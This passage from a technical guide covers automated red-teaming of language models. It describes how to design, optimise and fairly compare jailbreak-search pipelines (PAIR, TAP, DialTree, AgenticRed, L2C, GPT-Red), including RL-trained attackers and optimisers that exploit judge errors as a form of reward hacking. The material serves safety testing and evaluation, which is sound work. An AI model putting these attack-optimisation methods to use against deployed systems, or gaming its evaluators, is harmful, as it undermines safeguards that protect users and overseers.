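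Calls also differ in length. Suppose the attacker sees the full history of its own branch, and each past round adds 500 tokens. Over the whole search, it would read about 885,000 tokens of history in the single chain, 118,000 in the tree and 30,000 in the short chains. A limit on target queries alone would not account for this thirtyfold difference between the single chain and the short chains.

Which shape finds more successes depends on whether the hard part is finding a good opening idea or refining it over many rounds. If one opening idea in ten can lead to a success within three rounds, 20 independent openings have an 88% chance of including at least one such idea, compared with 27% for the tree's three openings and 10% for a single opening. The tree can still find new ideas when it branches later. If success always takes at least five rounds, the short chains cannot succeed. The 88%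 figure also holds only if the openings really differ, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that they often did not. Giving each chain a different persona or approach would help.

A reasonable way to start on a new target is to run short chains on a few behaviours, then run a tree on the behaviours where scores rise but no attempt succeeds.

### When to stop

After each reply, the pipeline can continue, retry, restart or end the search. Zhang and colleagues treat this choice as a separate module called flow control. When they swapped modules between methods, better flow control and better refinement each brought moderate gains, but how the attacker wrote its messages mattered more. A tester with a weak attacker should probably improve the attacker before adjusting the stopping rules.

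False alarms accumulate over rounds, as shown earlier, so the search should stop at an apparent success only if a second judge confirms it. If the second judge rejects it, the search should continue with its remaining budget.

With a graded score, the threshold for success matters too. When Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and lowered the threshold from 10 to 7, the ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured by a separate classifier, rose from 22.7% to 36.4%. Those percentages are consistent with 5 and 8 successes out of 22, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

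To decide how many rounds to allow, the tester can run a pilot and divide each round's new successes by the number of behaviours still unsolved when the round began. If the shop's 40 behaviours yield 4 confirmed successes in round one, 3 in round two, 1 in round three and none in round four, the rates are 10%, 8%, 3% and 0%. The shop could then start new chains on the 32 unsolved behaviours. If the first round of those chains succeeds on two of them, or 6%, restarting is a better use of queries than a fifth round of revision. Pipelines can also learn a stopping rule from earlier runs, as the next section describes for edits to a workflow.

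Within a single search, several signs suggest that more rounds on the same branch will be wasted:

- The best score has not risen for several rounds.
- New attempts are near-copies of old ones, or the critic keeps giving the same advice.
- Two attempts in a row have drifted off topic.
- The attacker has begun to refuse or to produce text the pipeline cannot parse.

Any of these is a reason to end the branch, but not necessarily the search on that behaviour. The remaining queries can go to a new opening or to another branch.

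The shop should settle these rules before comparing two versions of the assistant, because extending only the searches that look promising would raise the ASR of whichever version got the extra rounds. It should also record why each search ended. A failed search that used all 60 queries on varied, relevant attempts is some evidence that the assistant resists the behaviour being tested, but a search that ended because the attacker refused to continue is not.

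## Optimising the pipeline automatically

In the pipelines described so far, a person chose the modules, the feedback and the stopping rules. A program can make many of these choices, by trying variants, scoring them with the judge and keeping the best. It can change the modules' prompts, the attacker's weights, the whole design, or how the modules work together during a single search. Because the program selects variants by the judge's score, an accurate judge matters even more than in a hand-built pipeline.

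### Searching for better prompts

Haize Labs tuned its stack with MIPRO, one of several prompt optimisers in DSPy. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared MIPRO's successor, MIPROv2, with two others, GEPA and SIMBA. GEPA has a language model read the results of earlier prompts and propose changes. SIMBA tests prompts on small batches and writes new rules based on the items where results vary most.

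The study tuned the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and left the harmful questions unchanged. The optimisers looked for the system prompt s\* with the highest expected danger score:

s\* = arg max_s E[J(x, M(s, x))]

Here x is a question, M(s, x) is the target's reply under system prompt s, and J is a score from 0 to 1 given by GPT-5.1. The search began with a one-line instruction to always answer the question and used 150 questions from two public collections.

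| Average danger score | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Qwen 3 8B's average score rose the most, from 0.09 to 0.79. An average score is not an attack success rate, so 0.79 does not mean that 79% of the replies were harmful.

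SIMBA produced the highest score on every model. Shamsi and colleagues write that GEPA came second, but in their table MIPROv2 scored higher than GEPA on Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3 8B. The optimisers ran at different settings, so the results do not show which is best for a given budget.

GPT-5.1 produced both the score that the optimisers maximised and the final measurement. The researchers checked its judgements only by reading 25 replies themselves, and the paper describes no separate set of test questions. Some of the increase could therefore come from prompts that suit this judge or these questions.

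The results also depend on the attacker being able to write the system prompt, as a developer who builds on a model through its API can. The shop's customers can't, so to test what they could achieve, the shop should tune the attacker's instructions, as Haize Labs did, without changing the assistant's.

### Training the attacker

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes. The attacker makes many attempts, a judge rewards some of them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. DialTree, the method in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, applies this to conversations of up to five turns:

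1. The attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, learns from 397 example conversations that include a chain of thought before each message. Without this step it often refused to write attacks.
2. For each training goal, it writes four alternative messages at every turn. The target answers each one, which produces a tree of conversations.
3. The program removes malformed and off-topic branches and keeps at most 32 per turn.
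4. A small classifier scores the target's replies. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if any reply scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
5. The algorithm compares the conversations about the same goal. It makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The last step initially caused a problem because the algorithm's penalty for a failed conversation also applied to the markers that separated the attacker's reasoning from its message. Within 40 training steps, nearly all conversations were malformed and the reward had fallen almost to zero. The researchers fixed this by exempting the markers from the penalty in below-average conversations.

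The attacker trained against a single very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers tested it on 12 other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, with 200 behaviours that were not among its training goals. Its average ASR was 81.5%, compared with 37.0% for an attacker trained only on the example conversations. On Claude 4 Sonnet, reinforcement learning raised the ASR from 1.5% to 71%.

The reward classifier wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless inputs in one test set, so the attacker had many chances to exploit its errors. But GPT-4o judged the final test, and only its highest score counted as a success, so exploiting the classifier is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

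DialTree's lead over other methods depends on how many attempts each gets per behaviour. X-Teaming's average success rate on four of the targets rose from 44.9% with one attempt to 78.9% with five, while DialTree's rose from 85.1% to 99.5%. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed to train DialTree's attacker, which a tester would have to spread over many tests.

These targets are now old, and OpenAI has since trained attackers on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. It trains alongside several defender models, which earn rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled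 on a narrow class of attacks.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on indirect injection scenarios outside its training, where it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had. GPT-Red's attack success rate in these scenarios was below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A developer can therefore use a trained attacker to improve the target as well as to test it.

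### Evolving the whole design

A trained attacker still works within a structure that a person designed. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the structure too, as a program that calls the attacker, the target and the judge.

AgenticRed starts its search with an archive of two existing designs and their success rates. One is a version of Self-Refine, and the other repeatedly ranks and revises the reasoning given to the attacker. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three new programs. AgenticRed runs each program on 16 behaviours and returns any error messages to GPT-5 for repair. The program with the highest success rate then runs on 50 behaviours and enters the archive. Later generations also receive a record of failed and successful attempts. The search ran for ten generations and cost roughly $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it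 for computing hardware.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 4% | 14% | 58% |
| Adversarial Reasoning, the model for the second starting design | 60% | 88% | 80% |
| AgenticRed | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The evolved programs also worked on larger models without further tuning. They reached 100% on GPT-5.1 and 88% on GPT-5.2, but only 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

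A test on 16 behaviours is a noisy way to choose among three programs. If all three had a true ASR of 70%, the highest of their three scores would be about 80% on average, by chance alone. The second test on 50 behaviours reduces this problem, and Yuan and colleagues ran their final evaluation on behaviours that the search had not used.

The programs could also query the judge, a HarmBench classifier, and see its confidence in each verdict. Five people later read 200 responses and, by majority vote, judged 52 to be failed attacks. The classifier had labelled 13 of those as successes. AgenticRed's results on Llama 2 7B averaged 0.58 on StrongREJECT, which was not used in the search. The next-best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 0.12, but many of the replies behind AgenticRed's 96% ASR were probably still vague or incomplete.

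The results depended on both the designer model and the starting archive. With DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5 as the designer, the search improved only slightly on its starting designs. Without the stronger of the two starting designs, it stopped improving after the second generation. The programs also became alike, and the same two techniques, attack templates and recombining earlier prompts, appeared in all ten generations. The method is therefore better at improving known ideas than at finding new ones.

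### Editing the workflow during a search

AgenticRed produces one program and uses it for every behaviour. L2C (Learning to Coordinate), from Xing and colleagues, can rearrange the modules separately for each behaviour during the search.

L2C represents the pipeline as a graph. Each node is a module with a responsibility, an instruction, named inputs and a specified output. Edges set the order in which the modules run. Bindings specify which text goes into each input, and a final reference identifies which attempt goes to the target.

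In the Haize Labs stack, the second Attack module runs after the first but never receives the first module's attempt. L2C addresses this weakness by separating edges from bindings, so a new binding could deliver that attempt. The program also records what each module received, so missing information is visible in the log.

After each round, a *controller* model reads the graph, these records, the target's reply, the verdict and the remaining budget. It then chooses one of four actions:

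| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| CONTINUE | Runs the same graph again and allows edits afterwards |
| REFINE | Rewrites modules' instructions but leaves the arrangement alone |
| RESTRUCTURE | Adds or removes modules, or changes their responsibilities, order or inputs |
| LOCK | Keeps the graph for the rest of the search and makes no more controller calls |

The modules still receive new feedback after a LOCK, so the attempts can keep changing. A separate program checks each proposed edit and rejects invalid ones, such as an edit that would run a module before another module has produced the output it needs.

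To train the controller, Xing and colleagues paused searches after the first round and tried each possible action from the same state, running five continuations per action. An action counted as better than continuing if it raised the success rate at no more than 5% extra cost, or cut the cost by more than 5% without lowering the success rate. They kept a result only if it stayed the same when they left out any one of the five continuations. This produced 296 training examples, and they added 300 examples of valid edits.

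### What L2C costs and gains

L2C's budget covers all tokens, not just queries to the target. The cost of a search is

T = Σ (input tokens + output tokens)

where the sum includes every call to the controller, the modules, the target and the judge. Text that a module reads again counts again, as do failed calls and rejected edits. The average also includes failed searches.

The main test ran three searches for each of 159 HarmBench behaviours, with a limit of 8 million tokens per search. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, ran the attack modules in the configuration below. EvoSynth evolves attack programs for individual behaviours, and GRAFT-HB adapts a general workflow editor to red teaming. A later section describes AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer.

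| Method | ASR: Llama 3.1 70B | ASR: GPT-5.4 | Tokens (millions): Llama | Tokens (millions): GPT-5.4 | Target queries: Llama | Target queries: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C | 84.5% | 78.0% | 3.35 | 3.75 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| EvoSynth | 83.1% | 76.5% | 5.20 | 5.85 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| AgenticRed | 82.5% | 75.5% | 5.60 | 6.20 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| GRAFT-HB | 82.0% | 75.2% | 5.45 | 6.05 | 11.2 | 12.9 |
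| AutoRedTeamer | 79.0% | 71.0% | 3.85 | 4.30 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 76.2% | 68.5% | 4.10 | 4.65 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| PAIR | 68.5% | 59.0% | 2.45 | 2.85 | 18.4 | 21.6 |

L2C's main advantage over EvoSynth is that it used about 36% fewer tokens. Its ASR is only 1.4 to 1.5 points higher, or about seven searches out of 477, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. PAIR used even fewer tokens than L2C but had a much lower ASR.

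A limit on target queries would have covered almost none of this token use. Against Llama, the target accounted for only 0.11 million of L2C's 3.35 million tokens. The attack modules used 2.52 million, the controller 0.65 million and the judge 0.07 million.

L2C also used 12.4 billion tokens in development, before the test began, compared with 6.8 billion for AutoRedTeamer. L2C uses 0.5 million fewer tokens than AutoRedTeamer per search against Llama, so it would take 11,200 searches to make up the difference, even without counting the fine-tuning of the controller. If the shop used the same number of tokens, it would have to test its 40 behaviours 280 times. EvoSynth took 15.2 billion tokens to develop, so L2C's total is lower than EvoSynth's from the first search.

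The researchers also removed or restricted parts of L2C, with Llama as the target:

| Version | ASR | Tokens (millions) | Rejected edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full L2C | 84.5% | 3.35 | 1.5% |
| No LOCK action | 84.3% | 4.25 | 1.9% |
| Records without their sources and graph versions | 82.6% | 3.80 | 2.6% |
| Outcome-only feedback | 81.5% | 4.40 | 3.4% |
| Fixed organisation (instructions can still change) | 80.2% | 3.90 | 2.1% |
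| No edits after the start | 77.8% | 4.15 | – |
| Controller trained only on valid edits | 77.2% | 4.55 | 1.8% |
| Untrained controller | 75.0% | 4.85 | 14.8% |

LOCK saved tokens but hardly changed the ASR. Allowing structural changes raised it by 4.3 points, and showing the controller what happened inside the workflow raised it by 3.0. If all the searches were independent, the 95% margin of error on such differences would be close to 5 points, so neither gain is certain.

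A controller without training on search outcomes did slightly worse than no controller. Training the controller to write valid edits made little difference, because a valid edit can still be useless. A tester who uses an untrained model to reorganise a pipeline should therefore compare the result with the original pipeline.

### Why AgenticRed scored 75.5%

AgenticRed reached 100% on GPT-5.1 in its own report but 75.5% on GPT-5.4 in L2C's test. Both used a HarmBench classifier as the judge, but several other conditions differed:

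| | AgenticRed's own report | L2C's test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, among others | GPT-5.4 |
| Model that designed the programs | GPT-5 | Mixtral 8x22B |
| Source of the development behaviours | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, a different collection |
| Limit per behaviour | No shared token limit | 8 million tokens for all calls |
| Reported figure | Median of three runs | Average over three searches per behaviour |

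The newer target may be harder to attack, as the drop from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 suggests. The weaker designer probably mattered too, given the poor results with DeepSeek-R1. The token limit also affected AgenticRed, since at least a tenth of its searches against Llama used the full 8 million tokens. All these conditions differed between the two papers, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The 75.5% is a fair figure for AgenticRed under L2C's conditions, but it does not prove the original result wrong.

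### Why optimisation finds the judge's mistakes

An optimiser receives only the judge's score, which is the same whether the target failed or the judge made a mistake. Suppose the shop compares two attackers. Attacker A gets a real refund promise on 10% of behaviours, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the remaining replies. Attacker B gets a real promise on only 4%, but its questions lead the assistant to explain how long approved refunds take, and the judge wrongly flags 12% of those harmless replies.

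- Attacker A's reported rate: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8%
- Attacker B's reported rate: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.12 = 15.5%

The optimiser would keep attacker B and build the next variants from it, although B is less than half as good at finding real failures. An earlier section showed how a judge with a constant error rate produces more false successes as the number of rounds grows. Optimisation can also raise the error rate by favouring attempts that lead to replies the judge misreads.

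This has happened in other kinds of optimisation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that detected which keywords a judge preferred and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. This raised the score without improving the explanations. The judge's own prompt had a similar problem. The judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 examples used to tune that prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

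Attackers trained only on a judge's score can also drift from their goal. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that its attacker drew out replies that the judge rated unsafe but that did not match the original request. Its solution is to give no reward unless the attempt is similar enough to that request:

reward = judge's score if similarity(attempt, request) > τ, otherwise 0

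The program can check whether an attempt is on topic before it contacts the target, so off-topic attempts don't use up queries. It still cannot detect when the judge is wrong about an on-topic attempt.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they were being optimised. Human labellers reviewed the replies that an automated judge had flagged, and found those from later stages no more harmful than those from earlier ones. Optimisation therefore did not make the flags more reliable. The labellers did not see unflagged replies, so the attacks may still have produced a larger number of harmful replies.

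### Protecting the reward during training

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, studied this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They trained an attacker to test the guardrails, or input and output filters, around financial-services models. Each of the 50 training rounds has five steps:

1. **Generate:** the attacker writes 12 attempts for each of four goals.
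2. **Score:** the target responds, and a scorer gives each response a compliance score c from 0 to 1. Below 0.25, the attack counts as a success.
3. **Select:** the program removes invalid results, near-duplicates and groups in which every attempt earned the same reward.
4. **Train:** the algorithm updates the attacker's weights.
5. **Reload:** the updated attacker starts the next round.

The reward is r = 1 − c. The algorithm converts it into an advantage, which determines how strongly to encourage or discourage an attempt relative to the others with the same goal:

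A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the target fully resists all 12 attempts, but the scorer mistakenly gives one of them a reward of 1. The average is then 0.083 and the standard deviation 0.276. The false success gets an advantage of +2.4, while each of the other 11 gets −0.2.

Without the mistake, all 12 rewards would be 0 and the program would discard the group. An attacker trained on all-or-nothing rewards against a target that never fails would therefore learn only from the scorer's errors. Accurate graded scores reduce this problem because the attacker can also learn from partial progress.

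Liu and colleagues focus on two kinds of false success. The first occurs in tests of a filter meant to detect personal data, where the attacker must include a specified item, such as a particular phone number, in its text. If the attacker leaves the number out, the filter has nothing to detect, and its lack of response can look like a failure. The second occurs when the judge counts a different violation from the one under test. In the shop example, the judge might record a false refund promise because the assistant was rude.

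| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The target returns nothing, or the program cannot read the score | Record full compliance, then leave the attempt out of training |
| The specified data is missing or altered | Give no reward for evading the filter |
| The judge credits a different violation | Give the judge the exact goal and success criterion, and reject successes that belong to another goal |

These checks can make mistakes too. On 800 attempts written by attackers, the most accurate data checker, a model called Jev, missed 3.0% of the values that were present and accepted 2.5% of those that were absent. If a checker is too strict, the attacker loses credit for valid attempts.

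For the wrong-goal problem, the researchers collected 274 responses that Opus 4.8 had counted as successes but whose explanations suggested a different violation. One researcher read them all and confirmed that none had achieved the intended goal. Jev rejected 223 of them (81%). But Jev also rejected about a third of all the successes that Opus had recorded in the wider test set, so some of this result comes from Jev being stricter in general, not better at recognising the intended goal.

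A judge trained to imitate another judge is a poor safeguard. After training on Opus's verdicts, a small model called Laya agreed with Opus on 92.3% of cases, up from 52.7%. Laya is therefore a cheaper substitute for Opus, but it may have learned Opus's mistakes, and the study did not test it on the 274 false successes.

A judge can make such errors even when no attacker has been trained against it, so the false successes do not prove that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge. The study also did not test whether replacing the judge would produce a better attacker.

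GPT-Red's training uses similar checks. An invalid attack earns no reward. The program also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or reformat it, because otherwise the attacker could earn a reward without getting anything new from the target.

### Holding back a judge and some behaviours

Better rewards reduce false successes, but a tester still needs an independent final measurement. This requires a *held-out judge*, which has no influence on training, selection or stopping, and *held-out behaviours*, which the optimiser never uses. Testing on new behaviours shows whether the attacker has learned more than a few answers to the training items, but the original judge may make the same mistakes on them. A new judge can catch those mistakes, but its scores on the training behaviours alone cannot show whether the attacker works on others.

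*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used both safeguards. It trained an attacker on one set of goals with a language-model judge, then tested it on different goals with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained attacker still outperformed the original model, so its improvement did not depend entirely on the training judge or goals.

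*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) optimised its attack with StrongREJECT and rescored held-out behaviours with the HarmBench classifier. Under the HarmBench classifier, the attack succeeded more often than the comparison method on seven of eight targets and equally often on the other.

L2C also used the same two judges in the opposite roles, with the HarmBench classifier deciding when each search stopped and StrongREJECT rescoring the saved replies afterwards. Each search received the score of its best reply, or zero if it had none. With the Mixtral attacker, L2C averaged 0.698 on Llama and 0.624 on GPT-5.4, compared with 0.674 and 0.596 for EvoSynth and 0.512 and 0.425 for PAIR. All seven methods ranked in the same order as before on both targets, so L2C's lead does not seem to depend on the classifier alone.

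Rescoring cannot recover a search that ended too early because of a false alarm. Xing and colleagues had people check 100 replies from each of four configurations. For the Mixtral attacker and GPT-5.4, the classifier flagged 5.9% of the replies that people considered harmless. Such errors add up over the rounds of a search, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact success rates.

L2C also kept its training goals separate from its test behaviours and tested on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. On the 60 behaviours that do not overlap with HarmBench, its ASR against Llama was 84.5%, the same as in the main test, so it evidently generalises beyond HarmBench.

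The shop could have employees label the results on the behaviours it kept out of tuning. Human labels suit the final check because two language models may share the same blind spots. The shop should use these labels only once for each optimised attacker. If it compares ten attackers on them and reports the best, the held-out set has become part of the optimisation, and the shop needs new behaviours for an unbiased estimate.

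To catch problems earlier, the shop can set aside a few more behaviours and a second automated judge, and plot the attack success rate under each judge after every round of optimisation. If the rate keeps rising under the first judge but stays flat under the second, the shop should stop optimising and read the replies on which the judges disagree.

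## Comparing pipelines fairly and reporting the result

After tuning its attacker, the shop may want to know whether the new pipeline finds more than the old one, or whether this month's assistant is safer than last month's. Both comparisons use attack success rates, which depend heavily on the test conditions. AgenticRed, for example, reached 100% in one test and 75.5% in another.

### When two success rates are comparable

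Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix that mismatch. For a red-teaming pipeline, these conditions mean that both tests need the same behaviours, definition of success and way of combining attempts, and a judge that is valid for both systems.

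When attack success rates (ASRs) are measured on different sets of behaviours, one set may be easier than the other. A higher ASR for adult content than for fraud does not show that a model is weaker on adult content, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A tuned attacker's ASR on its training behaviours is also not comparable with another attacker's ASR on new behaviours.

How attempts are combined also affects the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which a method called Generation Exploitation had an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which uses the model's gradients to optimise a string of added text. Generation Exploitation picked the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got a single reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

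Repeating a request unchanged is a hard baseline to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods on the same model, scored by a different judge, the best method reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 other requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The ASR on Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to 50% when scored by their language-model judge, or to about 42% based on an informal reading of the replies. A pipeline that is allowed 50 attempts should therefore have to outperform 50 plain repeats.

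A judge can also be equally accurate on two assistants and still skew the comparison between them. Suppose each assistant fails on half the behaviours, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On assistant A, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless replies, so the measured ASR is 46%. On assistant B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured ASR is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. Testers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

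### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues showed that the way attempts are combined can easily determine the result of a comparison. They ran two attacks on 50 requests against Vicuna 7B. Rewriting has a model repeatedly rephrase the request, while DeepInception places the request in a fixed fictional story.

| Method | First protocol | ASR | Second protocol | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
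| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |
| DeepInception | One reply | 32% | Five replies | 66% |

Rewriting beat DeepInception by 32 points under the first protocol and trailed it by 50 under the second. The second looks fairer because each method gets at most five replies, but Nguyen and colleagues do not conclude that DeepInception is the better attack. The second protocol took away most of rewriting's replies and four of its five starting points, so a search that started badly could not try another. For the same five replies, rewriting also needs more model calls than DeepInception because it rephrases requests and checks for refusals. The researchers ran the experiment only once and had not checked their judge against human labels.

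A further test could separate the two changes by comparing five one-round rewriting searches with one five-round search. Both would use five replies, so any difference in results would come from the arrangement. Without such a test, the most useful result to report is the success rate at each of several budgets.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of queries

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 attacks this way. It gives every attack up to 100 target queries per request and calculates the ASR at each limit from 1 to 100. Refused, blocked and warm-up queries all count towards the limit. If a method samples several replies at once, each one counts.

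The attacks include three sets of fixed templates, seven methods that use an attacker model, and Best-of-N, which retries with small random changes to the text. The table shows results for six of these attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over five target models (two Llama 3.1 models, two gpt-oss models and GPT-4o).

| Method | 1 query | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
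| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every query budget, but the order below it changes with the budget. Among the eight methods that can use the full budget, PAIR ranks last with one query, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP ranks second up to ten queries and fourth at 100, where Best-of-N has overtaken it without using an attacker model. One set of eight fixed templates averaged 91.2%, more than any method in the table except ReNeLLM. A single judge decided when each search stopped, so its false alarms may have helped the methods that kept searching longest.

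Pipelines limited to the same number of target queries can still differ in the other resources they use. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target query but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed a limit of 13 target queries and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. The attacker model also matters. When He and colleagues replaced one small attacker model with another, results on JailbreakBench changed by up to 10.8 points.

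The ranking did not hold on newer targets. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 queries and a different judge, ReNeLLM averaged 35.3%, TAP 35.0% and Best-of-N 7.0%. The templates that had done well on the older models reached 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on each of the other two.

### Queries, tokens, compute and time

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares attacks at unequal budgets. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents that turns published attacks into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten targets with the same set of requests and the same judge. Each attack kept the settings from its original paper, because a shared limit might have forced it to run in a way its designers never intended. Because the budgets differed, they plotted each ASR against the average number of tokens used per request. PAIR had a high ASR but used far more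 tokens than ReNeLLM, whose ASR was also competitive.

Their work also shows that badly copied baselines often make comparisons unfair. The researchers reproduced five attacks twice, first from the papers alone and then with the official code as well. The average ASR was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. A tester who re-implements a rival method should first check that it comes close to its published result on the original target. Over all 30 attacks, the reproduced rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 points. PAIR was two points higher and TAP eight points lower.

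The best kind of search also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that refined their attempts using the target's replies averaged 71.5%, and attacks that sampled many independent variants averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the refining attacks averaged 26.8% and the sampling attacks 50.9%. The two groups differ in how they word their requests and in budget, so feedback is only one possible reason for the difference.

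A token limit counts a token from a small model the same as one from a very large model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens. Unlike running time, the FLOP count does not depend on the hardware.

One paper compared PAIR, GCG and a method that picks templates at random. On Qwen 2.5 7B with ten steps, PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests, the templates on 94% and GCG on 73%. To reach a 50% success rate, the templates needed an average of 22.8 trillion operations per request, PAIR 38.9 trillion and GCG 399.7 trillion. The top-ranked method therefore depends on whether the comparison limits steps or compute. The absolute compute figures look too low, because by the paper's own formula and stated input length,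 one verdict from its eight-billion-parameter judge would take about 29 trillion operations, more than the templates' whole search. Correcting this could change the gap between the methods.

| Limit on | Favours | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Pipelines that do a lot of work before each query, such as a tree with an off-topic check | Attacker, critic and judge calls |
| Tokens | Short prompts and histories, and very large attacker models | Differences in model size and price |
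| Compute | Templates and small attacker models | How often the target sees an attack; closed models' compute can only be estimated |
| Time | Many searches in parallel | Total work; results depend on hardware and rate limits |

The right limit depends on the question. A developer testing its own model mostly pays for tokens and time. An outsider attacking the shop's live chat has to worry about every message, because each one is another chance for the shop to notice and block the account. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, use this reasoning to reduce the credit for slow successes. Each request gets the score

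Z = max(0, S − 0.2(K/N)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the most allowed. A success on the first query earns 1, and one that takes the whole budget earns 0.8.

The discounted score can fail to show how early a pipeline succeeded. In Menon and Cheng's test, PAIR ran for its full 20 rounds on every request, so all three of its rates fell by exactly a fifth, for example from 60% to 48% on a model called Zephyr, regardless of how early it succeeded. The weight of 0.2 is also a choice, and changing it could reverse a close ranking. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary ASR beside the score, but a curve of success against budget would show more than either.

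### Plotting success against budget

To draw the curve, the tester runs each search to the largest budget and records the query on which it first succeeded. The horizontal axis shows the query limit, and the vertical axis shows the share of behaviours with a confirmed success by that point. The earlier pilot on the shop's 40 behaviours, with one query per round, gives these values:

| Query limit | Successes so far | ASR | 95% interval | Average queries used |
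|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10.0% | 4.0–23.1% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 20.0% | 10.5–34.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 20.0% | 10.5–34.8% | 3.5 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus margin when counts are small. They are wide because there are only 40 behaviours. The last column includes failed searches.

Curves also show when a larger budget is worthwhile. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested a refinement pipeline called JSB with limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. On five open-weight models, its average ASR rose only slightly, from 84.4% with 10 queries to 86.8% with 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40, while TAP reached 25% with 40. Stopping at five queries would have missed more than half of the successes JSB achieved on Claude Haiku 5.5 with 40.

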